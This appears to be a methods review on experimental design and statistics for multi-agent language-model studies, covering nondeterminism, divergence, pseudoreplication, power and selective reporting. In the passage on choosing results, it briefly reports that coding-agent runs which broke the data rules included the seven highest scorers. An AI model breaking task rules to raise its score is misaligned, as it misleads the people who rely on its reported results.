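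Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12. The variation disappeared when the calculations used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the Thinking Machines fix still depends on the type of chip, and offers a method that gives identical results on different types.

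An experimenter needs many runs even when a program is perfectly repeatable. If the program produces the same conversation 100 times, the experimenter has only one observation, and a trivial change at the start might have led to a different conversation.

### How small differences grow

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with committees of five agents that debated policy options for 20 rounds. Repeated runs on a fully controlled computer were identical. When the researchers reworded or reformatted a scenario without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and their final decisions often changed. These changes tended to affect decisions less when the agents gave a single judgement without talking, so conversation usually amplified the differences.

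Roles and mixed models affected how quickly runs diverged. One scenario was tested on commercial services at temperature zero. The estimated growth rates imply that, over 17 rounds, the distance between runs grew by a factor of about 1.5 for copies of one model without roles, about 2.5 for copies with roles, and five for different models without roles. Groups of varied agents may therefore need more runs than uniform groups.

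A change to a single token can change a committee's decision. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly altered the internal activity of a Qwen2.5 7B agent as it chose a token. The text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of trials where the top two candidates were nearly tied, and in none where one candidate was clearly ahead. The researchers followed 15 altered conversations to the end, and three reached a different decision. They had selected these 15 cases, so the result doesn't show how often one token changes a decision.

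Agents that work alone diverge in the same way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 attempts at software problems. In two attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt failed and the second succeeded. Runs can therefore diverge without any group effect, so researchers need a baseline without interaction to see whether a group adds to the divergence.

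*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) included a baseline in which agents could not see what others had chosen. Agents running on one of 13 models read the titles and lyrics of new songs and chose which to recommend. For each combination of model and display method, there were eight separate "worlds" of 720 agents, in which each agent saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Different songs became popular in different worlds. In the baseline, randomly formed groups of the same size recommended nearly the same mix of songs.

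The agents saw only counts, so this experiment tested social influence without conversation. But it shows that interaction can change how much outcomes vary, which comparing averages would not reveal. A large simulation may also contain few independent observations. Here, 5,760 agents in eight worlds produced only eight independent outcomes.

### Breakdowns that averages hide

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) had 12 pairs of agents build a Fibonacci game in C. Each pair had a designer and a programmer, and the pairs used different combinations of open models. Only one pair began with a correct program and kept it to the end. Three others began with a correct program but abandoned it after 3, 21 and 69 exchanges. The remaining eight never produced one.

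The table shows how often the C code in four of these conversations compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a working program.

| Pair | Messages with code that compiled | Correct game? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Llama 3.2 3B agents | 100% | Never |
| Two Qwen3 30B agents | 100% | Never |
| Two Llama 3.3 8B agents | 54% | Until exchange 69 |
| Two DeepSeek-R1 70B agents | 3% | Throughout |

The only successful pair had the lowest average compilation rate of the four. Most of its messages contained instructions for compiling and running the program instead of code. The two pairs with perfect rates wrote valid programs that did not solve the task.

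Averaging over all messages would also give the longest conversations the most weight. One pair repeated itself for 9,730 exchanges and another for 29, so the first would dominate the average.

The researchers ran each pair only twice and saw no substantial differences between the two runs. This is weak evidence that the results are stable, because a pair that succeeds half the time would get the same result twice in half of all cases. More runs would show how often each pair breaks down. An average score can hide this, because a pair that scores 70 in every run has the same average as one that scores 100 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest.

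### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Messages in one conversation share a history, so they tend to resemble one another more than messages from different conversations do. A hundred messages from one conversation therefore contain less information than a hundred from separate conversations. Treating messages from the same conversation as independent is called pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same reasoning to repeated sessions with a single model.

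The *design effect* measures how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per run and ρ is the correlation between messages in the same run. For 20 runs of 60 messages each with a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9. The 1,200 messages therefore give about as much information as 1,200 / 6.9 ≈ 174 independent messages.

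Even this small correlation would raise a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to nearly 50% if an experimenter compared two such conditions and counted every message as independent. Doubling the number of runs would double the information, but longer conversations would barely help, because 20 runs with this correlation can never carry more information than 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent messages.

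The simplest remedy is to calculate one score for each run and compare those scores. An experiment with 20 runs per condition then has 20 observations per condition, however many messages or agents each run contains.

The correlation between agents in the same run varies between studies. Zheng and colleagues measured how much agents' answers to a personality questionnaire changed over a run. They found correlations from −0.08 to 0.13, and the largest design effect was 1.91. With that design effect, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones.

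Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested how treating turns as independent affects results in 202 conversations between people and language models. Under that assumption, 65 associations passed a correction for multiple testing. Thirty of them lost significance once the analysis allowed for the links between turns and resampled whole conversations. The size of the problem depends on the data. One user supplied 79% of the data in this study, and at most about 5% of findings failed on three public collections of dialogues.

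### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a group succeeds in 50% of runs without conversation and 60% with it. By the usual standards, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The second figure is the test's *power*. The number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

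where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the experiment needs about 390 runs per condition, or 780 in all. With only 20 runs per condition, it would detect the difference about 10% of the time.

Detecting a persona-by-conversation effect of the same size takes more runs because the effect combines four success rates. If the rates are 50%, 50%, 50% and 60%, the four terms in the square brackets add up to 0.99. The experiment then needs about 780 runs of each version, or 3,100 in all, four times the total for the simple comparison. Detecting the five-point effect in the earlier invented example would take about 2,700 runs of each version.

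Using the same questions in every condition means fewer runs are needed. Suppose agents have an 80% chance of success on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. If conversation helps equally with both kinds, matching the questions cuts the number of runs needed by about a third.

Recent studies of single agents show how much variation to expect. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, each run covered 500 software problems, yet the highest and lowest scores of identical agents differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs. Detecting a two-point improvement would typically take nine such runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement would take 36.

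In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the combinations apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

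### Choosing results after seeing them

A large number of runs doesn't help if researchers report only the most interesting one. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen agent scored 0.80 in one attempt at an office task and 0.10 in another. Either transcript alone would be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run after inspecting the results.

The best run may also have scored highest because it broke the rules. In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Choosing the best valid program makes sense if the goal is to use it, but its score shouldn't be taken as typical of the agent.

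Researchers can set a rule in advance for choosing which transcript to quote, so that they don't pick one to suit their argument. Zheng and colleagues printed excerpts from the run closest to the average for its condition, and chose the agent closest to that run's average. A random choice would also work, and publishing every transcript lets readers check the selection.

Testing many outcome measures creates the same problem. If a study tests 20 independent measures and conversation affects none of them, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers can name one main measure beforehand and correct the p-values of the others for the number of tests. Fadel and colleagues applied such a correction in their study of opinions and stated their unit of analysis.

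Very small experiments can fail to distinguish even a large effect from chance. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the conditions. A two-sided test that compares the real division with all the others can't give a p-value below 0.10, however large the effect. Zheng and colleagues had only three runs per condition in several comparisons, so they treated those results as exploratory or as evidence only of the effect's direction.

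A pooled p-value can be tiny even when few groups pass the test individually, as in the guessing game described earlier. Pooling can therefore make an effect look more widespread than it is. If nine experiments have a p-value of 0.5 and a tenth has one of 0.000001, Fisher's method gives a combined value of about 0.005, although nine of the ten give no evidence of an effect.

The method also assumes that the tests are independent. If researchers measured the same outcome in ten nearly identical ways and got a p-value of 0.10 each time, pooling those values would wrongly give about 0.0008. Reporting the size of the effect in each model and task, with its margin of error, shows whether one result is responsible for the pooled finding.

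### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would cross the two types of prompt with four types of message. Groups of five agents would answer a question and then revise their answers over three rounds. Half the groups would have personas, and the other half would have irrelevant text of the same length in their prompts. Within each half, the agents would receive one of the following:

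- **No messages.** Each agent reconsiders its own answer.
- **Irrelevant messages.** The text comes from a discussion of a different question.
- **Recorded messages.** The text comes from an earlier group that discussed the same question with the same type of prompt.
- **Live messages.** The agents read and respond to one another.

In the recorded condition, all five agents should read the same conversation, each taking the place of one of the original speakers. Agents that read different recordings might share fewer mistakes than a live group, which could make their vote more accurate.

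All conditions should use the same number of tokens, and agents that receive no messages should still write. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why. Eight copies of Qwen3 122B filled in a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation about community grants. Their answers shifted by an average of 1.68 points, compared with 0.76 for agents that did nothing in between. Agents that spent the 30 rounds writing alone shifted by 1.45 points. About three-quarters of the apparent effect of conversation occurred without a partner, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The result was similar when the topic was the workforce.

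The experiment should use at least three current models from different companies and two kinds of task. In one, all agents would have the same information, as in a maths problem, while in the other each would have different facts. With 400 questions per task and two runs per question, each condition would have 800 runs for every model and task, enough to detect a ten-point persona-by-conversation effect. The total would be 38,400 runs, fewer than Bjarnason and colleagues collected. Running the conditions in random order would spread the effect of any unannounced model change across all of them.

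Before starting, the researchers would publish the prompts, the number of runs, the rule for handling failed runs and the main outcome, such as the share of runs in which a majority vote on the final answers is correct. They would also record the vote on the first answers and how much the results vary between runs.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| All conditions score about the same, with narrow margins of error | No sizeable effect, so chance may explain gains in smaller studies |
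| Personas help equally with and without live messages | The prompt |
| Final answers beat first answers, but live groups do no better than agents without messages | Extra computation |
| Irrelevant messages help as much as live ones | Extra text, or disruption of the first answer |
| Recorded messages beat irrelevant ones and match live ones | The content of other agents' messages |
| Live messages beat recorded ones | Mutual influence |
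| Live messages help more with personas than without | A persona-by-conversation effect |

A gain may have several causes. Suppose groups without personas score 60% with no messages, 62% with irrelevant messages, 67% with recorded ones and 68% with live ones. Of the eight-point gain, two points come from receiving any text, five from what the messages say and one from the agents responding to one another.
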